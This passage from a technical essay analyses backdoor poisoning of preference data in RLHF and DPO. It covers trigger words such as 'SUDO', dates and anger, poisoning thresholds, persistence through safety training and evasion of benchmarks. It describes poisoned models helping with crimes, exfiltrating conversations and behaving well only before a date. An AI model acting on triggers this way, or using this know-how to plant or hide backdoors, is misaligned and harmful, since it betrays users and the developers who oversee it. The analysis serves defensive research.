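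Under DPO, the chat model itself learns the ranking, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* examined that ranking in its experiment with 10% poisoned pairs. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence, and the planted behaviour was a negative opinion of it. Both models tested learned to rank the attacker's response higher on nearly all the poisoned pairs. They had trained on those same pairs, so the result confirms that models learn the false preference easily, but it doesn't show that they apply it to new comparisons, as the SUDO reward models did.

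General benchmarks for reward models have improved since 2023, but they too consist of ordinary prompts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* ran one of them, RewardBench 2, which covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other skills. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned model scored 41.8%. Beaver-7B, a safety-trained reward model of the same size with no known backdoor, scored 27.8%, so a developer using the benchmark to choose between the two would have picked the poisoned one. Two newer reward models from the Skywork series scored 83.0% and 87.0%, but *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested them only for other weaknesses and did not try to plant a backdoor in them. Its main contribution is a way to detect reversals from a model's internal activity, and the backdoor tests of that method also relied on the poisoned 2023 model. Reward models have become much more accurate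 than the ones Rando and Tramèr poisoned, but greater accuracy on ordinary prompts would not obviously prevent an inversion. In the toy model, greater accuracy means a larger $a$, so $b$ would take longer to overtake it, but there would still be no honest row to limit $b$.

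## Does the inversion survive into the finished chat model?

A poisoned reward model can harm users only through a chat model trained on its scores. Rando and Tramèr therefore used their poisoned 7B reward models to train LLaMA-2 chat models with 7B and 13B parameters, using PPO. They took 224 random prompts from the test set and had the finished models answer each one with and without "SUDO" at the end. They then scored the answers for harm with a reward model trained on clean data, leaving the trigger out of the prompts so that any difference in score came from the answers alone.

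The backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% in both model sizes and grew stronger at 10%. The abrupt change between 4% and 5% is surprising, because the 7B reward models at those two rates were almost equally inverted. Rando and Tramèr plot the scores but give no success rate, so the 5% threshold is a judgement about where the triggered answers become clearly worse.

The sample answers show the same change. One test prompt asked whether to run over a person who was blocking the car. With "SUDO" added, the 7B and 13B models both still objected or avoided the question at 1% and 4% poisoning. At 5%, the 13B model agreed that running the person over was the only way, while the 7B model rambled and ended with a question. At 10%, both models said yes.

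The average harmlessness score on ordinary prompts did not change as the poisoning rate rose, but that doesn't mean the answers were good. At 10%, both models answered the ordinary version of the car question with only an ellipsis. A reader would notice this but might not suspect poisoning, because the unpoisoned models had replied "Sorry, what?". Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

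Three more results show what the backdoor depends on:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data, without PPO, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics, even at 5% and 10%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that reinforcement learning is what makes it universal.
- A second pass through the prompts during PPO made the attack work at 3%, though less well than a single pass at 5%.
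- Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at 3%, but the trigger then had little effect on other harmful topics, even though the reward model's inversion had spread well beyond murder.

A rate of 3% means about 1,276 rows, which three members of the imaginary team of 70 could supply.

### Why PPO needs more poison

The attacker's main difficulty is that he cannot choose the answers that PPO rewards. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the chat model answers a triggered request harmfully with probability $q$ and otherwise refuses, and that the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer $m$ points higher. The expected score is then $qm$ plus a constant. Training adjusts the log-odds of a harmful answer, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the slope of the expected score with respect to $z$ is $m\,q(1-q)$. If a share $p$ of the prompts contains the trigger,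 the total push towards harm is

$$p\,m\,q(1-q)$$

When harmful answers are rare, the push towards them is very weak. It is about 25 times weaker at $q = 1\%$ than at $q = 50\%$, so the behaviour spreads slowly at first and then quickly. A second pass gives it more time to spread, which fits the result at 3%. As Rando and Tramèr point out, more poisoned rows both make the reward model more confident and put more triggered prompts into PPO, so $m$ and $p$ both rise. The reward model still rewards refusals on all the ordinary prompts, and until the chat model learns to treat triggered prompts differently, this probably lowers $q$ on them too.

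Rando and Tramèr offer another explanation. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate many wrong labels, and this may protect it from malicious ones. But the reward model learns from the same noisy labels, and 0.5% poisoning was enough to disrupt it.

The 5% threshold also depends on the experimental setup, parts of which favour the attacker. Nobody checks the labels, and PPO reuses every prompt from the comparisons without the generated prompts that Anthropic added in 2022, which would dilute them. The models had also seen the poisoned rows during supervised fine-tuning, which probably raised $q$ before PPO began.

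Rando and Tramèr used an old, finished dataset, which could have made the attack look harder than it is. The responses came from models outside the experiment, whereas a real annotator talks to the model that the developer is training and can look for requests that it answers badly. They warn that an attack on live data collection might develop differently.

### Direct preference optimization

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that an attacker who chose rows at random had to poison about 4 to 5% of the data under DPO, much the same as under PPO, even though DPO should be easier to poison. Under DPO, the chat model trains on the attacker's chosen response however unlikely it was to write that response itself. The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters on the same harmlessness data, again with a trigger at the end of the prompt and swapped labels.

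The attack worked much better when they selected which comparisons to poison. They first trained a copy of the model on the clean data, ranked all the comparisons by how strongly that copy had learned to favour the chosen response, and poisoned those at the top. The table gives the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts, as rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoning rate | Random rows, 2 passes | Random rows, 5 passes | Selected rows, 2 passes | Selected rows, 5 passes |
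|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, 0.5% of selected rows did as much damage as 4% of random ones, but after two passes they had done hardly any. The 0.5% dose was also weaker on Mistral, where the gap between triggered and ordinary answers, as measured by the clean reward model, was 1.62 points after five passes, compared with 4.57 points at 1%. The headline figure of 0.5% therefore applies to a long training run on one of the models. The figures for random rows are also noisy, since Llama 2 was less harmful at 5% than at 4% after five passes.

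Even an annotator who had such a copy could hardly use it, because most of the selected rows would belong to other people. If the 212 most useful rows were spread evenly over a team of 70, each annotator would have about three. Nor could he reliably substitute another model, because Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5% of rows, and Llama 2 had almost none in common with either. The selective attack is a more realistic threat from someone who can alter a finished dataset and knows which open model its users will train.

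The similar thresholds for random rows suggest that PPO's resistance can't be explained entirely by the model's need to happen to generate harmful answers during training. Part of the difficulty may be that a model can learn to rank a harmful answer above a refusal without becoming likely to write it. DPO's implied score measures how much more probable a response has become than it was in the starting model. Suppose a refusal was originally 1,000 times as likely as a harmful answer. If DPO gives the harmful answer a lead of 0.2 points at $\beta = 0.1$, the ranking has reversed, but the odds have changed only by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7. The refusal is still 135 times as likely. The lead would have to reach about 0.7 before the two were equally likely. A smaller $\beta$ lowers that requirement, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller $\beta$ were easier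 to poison. The BenchDoor experiment found a similar gap between learned preferences and written answers.

### Poisoned public datasets

Many developers download comparisons instead of hiring annotators, which lets an outsider write complete poisoned rows. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 such rows to a Reddit-based dataset (1% of its comparisons) and 2,000 to Anthropic's helpfulness data (4.6%). As in their reward-model tests, they wanted favourable or unfavourable mentions of a chosen target.

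Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model with Best-of-N, a simpler form of reinforcement learning than PPO. The model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. They counted the attack as a success if the intended mentions increased from round to round and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. After three rounds, it had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and attitude. Favourable mentions reached 95% or more for all six targets on the Anthropic data and for four of six on the Reddit data. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases stayed at 3% or less.

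These results support the idea that the model has to produce the wanted behaviour sometimes before reinforcement learning can spread it. Every attack succeeded in which the model already mentioned the target in the wanted way in more than 5.3% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of including such a mention, the chance of finding at least one among 32 is

$$1 - (1-0.053)^{32} \approx 0.82$$

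At 0.5%, the chance would be only about 15%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who poisons only the reward model will probably fail unless the clean chat model already mentions the target often enough.

They suggest taking the data for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned chat model's answers, it picked few with the planted mentions until most of the answers contained them. They did not train further on those choices, so this only approximates the defence. The attack would also be easier to notice than SUDO, because testers don't need a secret word to spot a model that praises one company in nearly every answer, even to unrelated questions.

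### When ordinary training strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can also help an attacker who has not touched the reward model. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the examples for supervised fine-tuning so that two models, the open Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to consult an outside tool the attacker controlled. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases, so a test at that point would probably have missed it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 40 to 98% of cases on inputs like those in training, and in 13 to 30% on a separate evaluation.

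The tool always gave correct answers, so a model that consulted it earned more reward than one that worked alone. In the formula for PPO, $q$ was tiny but $m$ was positive, so training made the model call the tool more often. The tool's replies could also give the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when it no longer called the tool.

Zhang's attacker poisoned example answers, not comparisons, so this result doesn't lower the 5% threshold for the SUDO annotator. A reward model trained on honest labels also wouldn't reward harmful answers the way Zhang's reward favoured correct ones. But an annotator who both wrote some of the example answers and judged responses could use the answers to raise $q$ and use false labels to make $m$ positive. The experiment also shows that a near-zero success rate halfway through training is weak evidence about the finished model.

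Automatic checks don't rule out backdoors at this stage of training either. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers by adding a small amount of poisoned data, without changing the checker. That attack needs access to the training tasks, which an annotator who only compares answers doesn't have.

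### A percentage or a fixed number?

All the thresholds for preference data so far are percentages of a fixed dataset. For pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, Souly and colleagues (2025) instead found that a small and nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough to implant simple behaviours, however large the rest of the data. This account of their result comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

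The toy model of the reward model gives some reason to expect the same of comparisons. Suppose $N$ comparisons include $n$ false rows. At each step, the average push on $b$, the number that lets the trigger reverse the ranking, is proportional to $n/N$. One pass through the data takes a number of steps proportional to $N$, so the total push depends mainly on $n$. Extra honest rows can still raise $a$, which $b$ must exceed, but noisy labels limit how far it rises. If honest annotators follow the rule 74% of the time, $a$ settles at about 1.05.

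This argument is weaker for the chat model. In a huge project, a fixed number of rows might invert the reward model without giving the chat model a backdoor. The additional honest prompts train the chat model more to refuse, which may make harmful answers too rare for PPO to reward.

Rando and Tramèr ran a second PPO pass and took the result as evidence that the percentage of poisoned data matters, rather than the number of poisoned examples. Two passes at 3% poisoning used about 2,550 triggered prompts, more than the 2,127 in one pass at 5%, yet produced a weaker backdoor. But the reward model at 3% was also less inverted, and further PPO could not change that. A better test would keep the 2,127 poisoned rows fixed and add increasing numbers of unpoisoned ones. Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Pathmanathan and colleagues did this.

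The number needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch as agents that run commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made them run the attacker's script. They tried a rare string of characters as the trigger and counted the attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked. In one run of a 4B model, about 500,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.0%, while 2,500 gave 1.4%. An intermediate rate of poisoning gave only 0.8%, so the low figures are too noisy to rank. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage either. But it does show that a few thousand documents may be far too few for a reliable backdoor.

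Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, all with a special instruction in the prompt. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% under the special instruction but did not change under the ordinary prompt.

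Clarke and colleagues explain that the clean examples teach the model which feature the bad behaviour goes with. In the poisoned data alone, the task and the special instruction always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the behaviour with either. Similarly, if every row in the toy reward model's data contained the trigger and a false label, training could fit them all by lowering $a$, and the model would prefer harm with or without the trigger. Honest rows without the trigger keep $a$ high, so training has to use $b$ to fit the poisoned rows. A lower percentage of poisoned data is therefore not automatically safer, but Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and specially constructed data, not with RLHF, so they don't show that a larger honest dataset would help the SUDO annotator.

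### Can later safety training remove a backdoor?

A developer may train a model further after the poisoned stage, with better data and more trustworthy annotators. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived clean safety training. In a newer experiment, Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining, at 0.1% of the text, and tracked it through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task.

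They tested two triggers: the rare string, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a normal request. In the 4B model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The rare string worked on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The DPO stage used clean harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, the same kind of data that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned, but it left both backdoors almost intact.

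*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports similar persistence in coding agents built on Qwen3.5, an open family of models. Supervised fine-tuning planted a backdoor that worked 94.8% of the time in a 4B model and 84.1% in a 9B model. After clean reinforcement learning, the rates were 96.2% and 83.8%. The poisoning had also lowered the 4B model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 42.9 to 38.1, and the clean training raised it to 40.9. Further training could thus remove a sign of poisoning without removing the backdoor.

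Clean training weakens some backdoors. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo planted one triggered by input length, and it still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). *AdvBDGen*, by Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, describes existing backdoors as either hard to install during alignment or easy to detect and remove.

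The toy model suggests why clean comparisons alone may fail to close the backdoor. Their prompts don't contain the trigger, so they never push $b$ down. They could close the backdoor only by raising $a$ above $b$, and the push on $a$ weakens as the model gets better at ordinary prompts. If poisoning left $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 4, the push would start at 0.12 and shrink to 0.018 by the time $a$ reached 4.

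The evidence for persistence comes mostly from planted commands and similar actions, which harmlessness comparisons may never discourage. The SUDO backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes, so more of the training's effect might carry over to triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr did not test later safety training. In their 5% models, however, the backdoor formed while the other 95% of comparisons were teaching the model to prefer harmless answers. A developer who knew the trigger would have a much easier job, because honest comparisons containing "SUDO" would push $b$ down directly.

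## Would ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness benchmarks reveal it?

Developers seldom know what trigger to look for, or whether there is one. Before a release they run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A harmlessness benchmark usually counts how many harmful requests the model refuses. In a helpfulness benchmark, a person or another model often compares the new model's answers with reference answers. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned chat models kept their usual harmlessness scores on ordinary prompts, so a benchmark could expose the backdoor only if some of its prompts contained "SUDO".

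### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a share $\tau$ of all prompts contains the trigger, and that the model gives a harmful answer with probability $q_0$ when the trigger is absent and $q_1$ when it is present. A benchmark estimates the average of the two:

$$F = (1-\tau)\,q_0 + \tau\,q_1$$

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, $q_0$ is 2% and $q_1$ is 100%, then $F$ is 2.0001%. A benchmark of 10,000 prompts would probably not contain the trigger at all. The chance that it does is

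$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. For a 95% chance of including it even once, the developer would need about three million prompts. And one extra failure among 10,000 answers would raise the measured rate by only 0.01 percentage points, while the sampling error at a failure rate of 2% is about 0.27 points either way.

A perfect result has the same weakness. If a model's true failure rate is $F$, the probability of seeing no failures in 10,000 prompts is $(1-F)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $F$ is about 0.03%, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95% confident that $F$ is below that. But this limit applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark. It is useful for predicting what ordinary users will see, because $\tau$ is tiny for them too. For someone who types the trigger every time, $\tau$ is 1 and the failure rate is $q_1$, which the benchmark did not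 measure. A published refusal rate is therefore no evidence about planted triggers unless the developer also looked for them in some other way.

### Twenty-two poisoned models without their trigger

This arithmetic assumes that poisoning does not change $q_0$. If the planted behaviour leaked into answers to ordinary prompts, a benchmark might detect it without containing the trigger. The broadest test of such leakage is PoisonBench (Fu et al., ICML 2025), which used DPO to train 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on poisoned comparisons whose prompts ended with the question "What do you think?".

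PoisonBench tested two attacks. In content injection, the model learns to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the trigger is present. The researchers poisoned 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by having a language model rewrite the chosen responses to include the mention, which a SUDO annotator could not do. The second attack, alignment deterioration, makes the model less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. For this attack, the researchers swapped the labels on 3,098 comparisons, or 5% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates these four qualities separately.

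Fu and colleagues gave each poisoned model two scores. For content injection, let $f$ be the share of answers that mention the target:

$$\text{attack success} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}} \qquad \text{stealth} = 1 - \left|f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a clean reference model. For alignment deterioration, $f$ is instead the average score that a separate reward model gives for the chosen quality, and attack success is the drop in that score. A stealth score of 99% means that, without the trigger, the poisoned model differs from the clean one by one point. The table shows five of the models, with each figure averaged over four targets or four qualities.

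| Model | Injection, attack success | Injection, stealth | Deterioration, attack success | Deterioration, stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.7 | 99.4 | 26.9 | 99.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 12.0 | 92.8 | 24.0 | 99.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 99.7 | 29.1 | 99.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 81.9 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 99.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 54.0 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 98.9 |

Average stealth scores were above 98% for all 22 models under alignment deterioration and for 19 of them under content injection. Llama-3-8B scored 63.7 for helpfulness when trained on clean data. In the version poisoned against helpfulness, the trigger lowered the score by 48 points, but without the trigger the score was within 0.7 points of the clean model's.

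A model that learned nothing from the poison would also have a stealth score close to 100%, so a high score does not always mean that a backdoor is well hidden. Yi-1.5-9B hardly responded to content injection, so its 99.4% is weak evidence of stealth. The strong attacks are better evidence, and they did not leak into untriggered answers more than the weak ones did. Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned the target in most triggered answers and almost never otherwise, whereas Llama-2-13B learned the attack poorly and leaked the most.

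Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 series, average attack success for content injection rose from 8.0 at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.3 at 14 billion, then fell to 54.0 at 32 billion. In the Yi series, it fell as model size increased.

### What the exceptions would look like to a developer

Llama-2-13B's stealth score for Starbucks was only 83.8%. The clean reference model had mentioned Starbucks in 3 of 8,552 answers, so the poisoned one must have mentioned it in about 16% of answers to ordinary prompts. Anyone who read 20 of them would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, and wouldn't need a reference model to find it odd. But an automatic score could easily miss it. When Fu and colleagues had a reward model rate the rewritten training responses, those that mentioned Starbucks averaged 60.4, slightly above the 59.1 of the originals, so a benchmark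 that used a similar judge would not penalize them.

Most readers would miss smaller leaks too. The targets are so rare in normal answers that even a stealth score of 98% reflects a large increase in mentions. The poisoned Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 98.1% for Tesla, which means it mentioned Tesla in about 165 of 8,552 ordinary answers, compared with four for the clean model.

The other exception was an experiment on Anthropic's data with Llama-2-7B. Poisoning aimed at helpfulness gave a stealth score of 87.7% under DPO, meaning the model's helpfulness on ordinary prompts differed from the clean model's by about 12 points. Under identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, the gap was 21 points. Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resistant of the five methods they tested because the trigger had the least effect under it, but poisoning also changed ordinary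 answers the most under IPO.

A developer would see only the final score, not the 12-point gap. Clean models in the UltraFeedback experiments had helpfulness scores from 41 to 65, so a score lowered by 12 points could look like the result of a weaker starting model or badly chosen training settings. Comparison with a clean reference model would reveal the gap, but developers usually lack one.

Harmlessness is closer to the SUDO case, and the same experiment found no such leak in harmlessness scores. After DPO training, the trigger lowered Llama-2-7B's harmlessness score by 22.7 points, while the score on ordinary prompts stayed within 0.7 points of the clean model's.

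A developer who didn't know the trigger would not see the fall in helpfulness that PoisonBench reports for content injection. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with the preferred responses in Anthropic's data. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of the comparisons for helpfulness, but the version poisoned to mention Trump won only 26%. According to a footnote, this test measures side effects on prompts with the trigger, so it doesn't show that ordinary tests catch content injection. The win rates also come from samples of only 100 prompts.

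### Rare triggers work better

Fu and colleagues found that rare triggers, which benchmarks are likely to miss, were also easier to teach than common ones. They repeated the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B with eight triggers. Attack success was 5.6 with "What do you think?" and 6.7 with "please", but 96.6 with "SUDO", which had a stealth score of 99.99%. On Qwen-1.5-14B, attack success was 3.4 with "please" and 99.4 with "SUDO".

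The toy reward model from earlier suggests why. "Please" and "What do you think?" presumably also occur in many honest comparisons, which lower $b$, the number that lets the trigger take effect. Only the malicious annotators write "SUDO", so honest comparisons don't lower $b$ for it. Benchmarks don't contain the word either, because it is so rare.

The amount of poison matters more than the paper's summary suggests. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with $r$. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

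$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. But on this line, a poisoning rate of 0.1% multiplies the mentions by only $e^{0.14}$, or 1.15, while a rate of 3% multiplies them by about 74. A benchmark would miss very small doses of this attack mainly because they would have little effect.

### Triggers that start by themselves

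The share of prompts with the trigger, $\tau$, may change after the benchmark. Fu and colleagues tested this by adding a line stating the current year to every training prompt. The year was 2022 or 2023 in clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 in the 3% that were poisoned. They then tried years that had not appeared in training.

Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 when the year was given as 2020 to 2023. It fell to 27 for 2024 and 2025, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Qwen-1.5-14B's score fell from about 63 to between 18 and 19 for all four later years. Both models had learned something like "from 2024 onwards" and applied it to dates that were not in their training data. Version numbers had a similar effect, though Llama-3-8B's drop was smaller and shrank somewhat for later versions.

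If a developer's prompts included the date, a model with this backdoor could pass every benchmark one year and fail for all its users the next, because $\tau$ would jump from 0 to 1 overnight. A tester who thought to change the date in the prompts could find the fault.

Fu and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it judges that it is still in training. Their experiment shows something narrower, since the poisoned data directly taught the models to behave differently on either side of a boundary. It also needed a year in all the clean prompts, so a few annotators would have to rely on the developer to put dates there.

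### Triggers in ordinary conversation

Some triggers could occur in a benchmark by chance. "What do you think?" is a normal question, and similar wording can partly activate the backdoor. In the Llama-3-8B model poisoned against helpfulness, the exact phrase lowered the score by 48 points, "What are your thoughts?" lowered it by 19, and five other paraphrases lowered it by between 2 and 14.

A benchmark can include the trigger and still not reveal the behaviour. If one prompt in 1,000 ended with the exact phrase, a benchmark of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten such prompts. If each lost 48 points, the average score would fall by only 0.05 points. To detect the behaviour, the developer would have to read the ten bad answers and notice what their prompts had in common.

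Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, studied a backdoor triggered by anger instead of a particular phrase. The attacker, who has an annotator's access, adds angry sentences to violent requests and marks the harmful response as preferred. The model should then help with violent requests from angry people and behave normally with everyone else. Real users could trigger the backdoor without knowing it exists.

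Researchers poisoned 1% or 10% of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and tested the models on violent requests accompanied by angry sentences that had not appeared in training. After DPO, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of these requests at 1% poisoning and 85.6% at 10%. The backdoor also worked in conversation. When a model refused a violent request and the simulated user responded angrily, the model gave in within three attempts 75% of the time. A benchmark that asks each question once, in a neutral tone, would miss the backdoor.

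However, these models were far from safe without the trigger. Dutta and colleagues trained other copies of Llama-3.1-8B with "SUDO" as the trigger and gave them the same kind of angry requests, without that word. These copies still answered 48% of the requests harmfully at 1% poisoning and 51% at 10%. The angry trigger therefore accounts for perhaps 24 to 34 percentage points of the success rate, and the rest may be ordinary weakness. Ordinary weakness may also explain much of the attack's success under PPO at only 1% poisoning. Llama-3.2-3B answered 65.5% of the angry requests harmfully, but the SUDO version answered 43.7% of such requests harmfully without its trigger. The result therefore may not show that the poisoning threshold is much lower than Rando and Tramèr's 5%.

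The claim that the poisoned models behave normally on other inputs is also weaker than it looks. Dutta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at 10% poisoning on 200 "normal" prompts, and 28.1% of the answers, or about 56, were harmful. Only 50 of the prompts were violent requests without anger. The other 150 were ordinary helpfulness prompts, 50 of them with an angry sentence added. At least six harmful answers must therefore have come from prompts that did not ask for violence, and most of the rest probably came from the 50 that did.

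A harmlessness benchmark consisting only of violent requests would give this model a terrible score, and a careful developer would not release it. But the SUDO version had almost the same rate, 28.0%, on the normal prompts, so the bad score would not be evidence that anger was the cause. The developer would need a clean reference model to tell whether poisoning contributed to the score.

A conversation can also trigger a backdoor unintentionally by becoming long enough. The Microsoft and Institute of Science Tokyo researchers call their length-triggered attack MetaBackdoor. In one demonstration, Help Net Security reports, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 500 English words. The prompts that Fu and colleagues poisoned in Anthropic's data averaged about 107 words, so a benchmark of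 similar prompts would mostly stay below that threshold, while a benchmark of long documents would exceed it on every prompt.

Testers who suspect that prompt length is a trigger can vary the length of a prompt while keeping its meaning the same. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor, but these were fine-tuning examples with the attacker's output written out in full. The result does not show that a model could learn to react to length as easily from comparisons.

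### Harm that safety benchmarks do not measure

A benchmark can also contain the trigger and elicit the planted behaviour but still give a good score, because it measures something else. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose longer answers as their attacker's goal. Longer answers aren't harmful in the usual sense, but they cost users and providers money because many AI services charge by the token.

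In a separate experiment from the one with "How" questions, the researchers ran the attack without a trigger. They again swapped 5% of the labels, choosing rows where the rejected response was much longer but the swap would do little damage to safety. After PPO, the average answer was 36% longer, up from 63 tokens to 86. A clean harmlessness reward model scored the new answers slightly higher on average than before, at 2.69 instead of 2.54. A separate safety classifier flagged 9.9% of answers as harmful, up from 7.4%, but a developer who saw only the 9.9% could not tell that the rate had risen.

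Longer answers might not look suspicious, because preference data from honest annotators can also make a model's answers longer. In UltraFeedback, the preferred responses average 222 words and the rejected ones 169. With "How" as the trigger, the poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of "How" questions and 54% of other questions. A developer could find this difference by comparing answer lengths across question types, but a harmlessness benchmark doesn't record length.

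Fu and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that detects unsafe text, to filter out unsafe answers from the poisoned Llama-3-8B, but this made little difference even on triggered prompts. The trigger reduced helpfulness by 47.5 points with the filter and 48.0 without it. They suggest that the filter mostly detects safety problems, not changes in other qualities. The SUDO annotator's planted behaviour, help with crimes, is therefore one of the easier kinds for a safety benchmark to detect, provided that the prompts contain the trigger.

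Excessive refusal is harder to detect, because a test that counts refusals as safe may reward it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) used supervised fine-tuning with 2% poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that made models refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use, where a refusal could do real damage. The models were then tested on FalseReject, a benchmark that checks whether models answer harmless questions on sensitive subjects. It missed the backdoor because the test set contained no questions on the two targeted subjects. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 53.0 to 90.3, while the model refused 91.7% of harmless requests on those subjects.

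### When training on poisoned data raises the score

Most poisoning experiments are designed to leave benchmark scores unchanged. BenchDoor attacks are designed to raise them, so that a developer has a reason to use the poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested 30 combinations of task, model and type of access, all using supervised fine-tuning with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. The benchmark score rose in every combination, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger.

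In six of the 30 combinations, the attacker could alter only the training data, which is closest to an annotator's position. The gains ranged from 2.3 to 37.3 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.6%. But when the options had labels in parentheses, such as "(A)" instead of "A.", the model picked the first option in 95.8% of the questions it got wrong. A developer who also ran a test with labels in parentheses would probably notice this immediately. Running two benchmarks that ask similar questions in different formats can therefore reveal more than running one larger benchmark.

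The gain came from the clean part of the data. When the attacker controlled only the training data, more poison meant a smaller gain on all three tasks. But a developer who compared the model before and after training would see only the net improvement.

The same paper's smaller DPO experiment, which planted a negative opinion of artificial intelligence, is more relevant to preference data. It used Anthropic's comparisons, with 10% of the pairs poisoned, to train two models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

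| Model | Helpfulness before DPO | Helpfulness after | Planted opinion before DPO | Planted opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 76.5% | 1% | 7% |

The helpfulness figures are win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, and the last two columns give the share of new prompts about AI that drew the negative opinion. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 18.3 points, which a developer would normally take as a sign of good data. But its backdoor was weak, and Pythia-2.8B, which had a stronger one, gained only one point. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* ran each configuration once, so a one-point gain could easily be chance.

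The comparison is also with the models before DPO, not with models trained by DPO on clean data, which might have improved even more. The results therefore don't show that poison improves helpfulness, or even that it does no harm. Every developer can compare a model with its own earlier version, but these results show why that is a poor substitute for comparing it with a clean reference model. In PoisonBench, poisoning under DPO changed ordinary helpfulness by 12 points in one case. If poisoning caused a loss of that size but the honestly labelled preference pairs produced a larger gain, the developer would still see an improvement.

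### Faults that users notice

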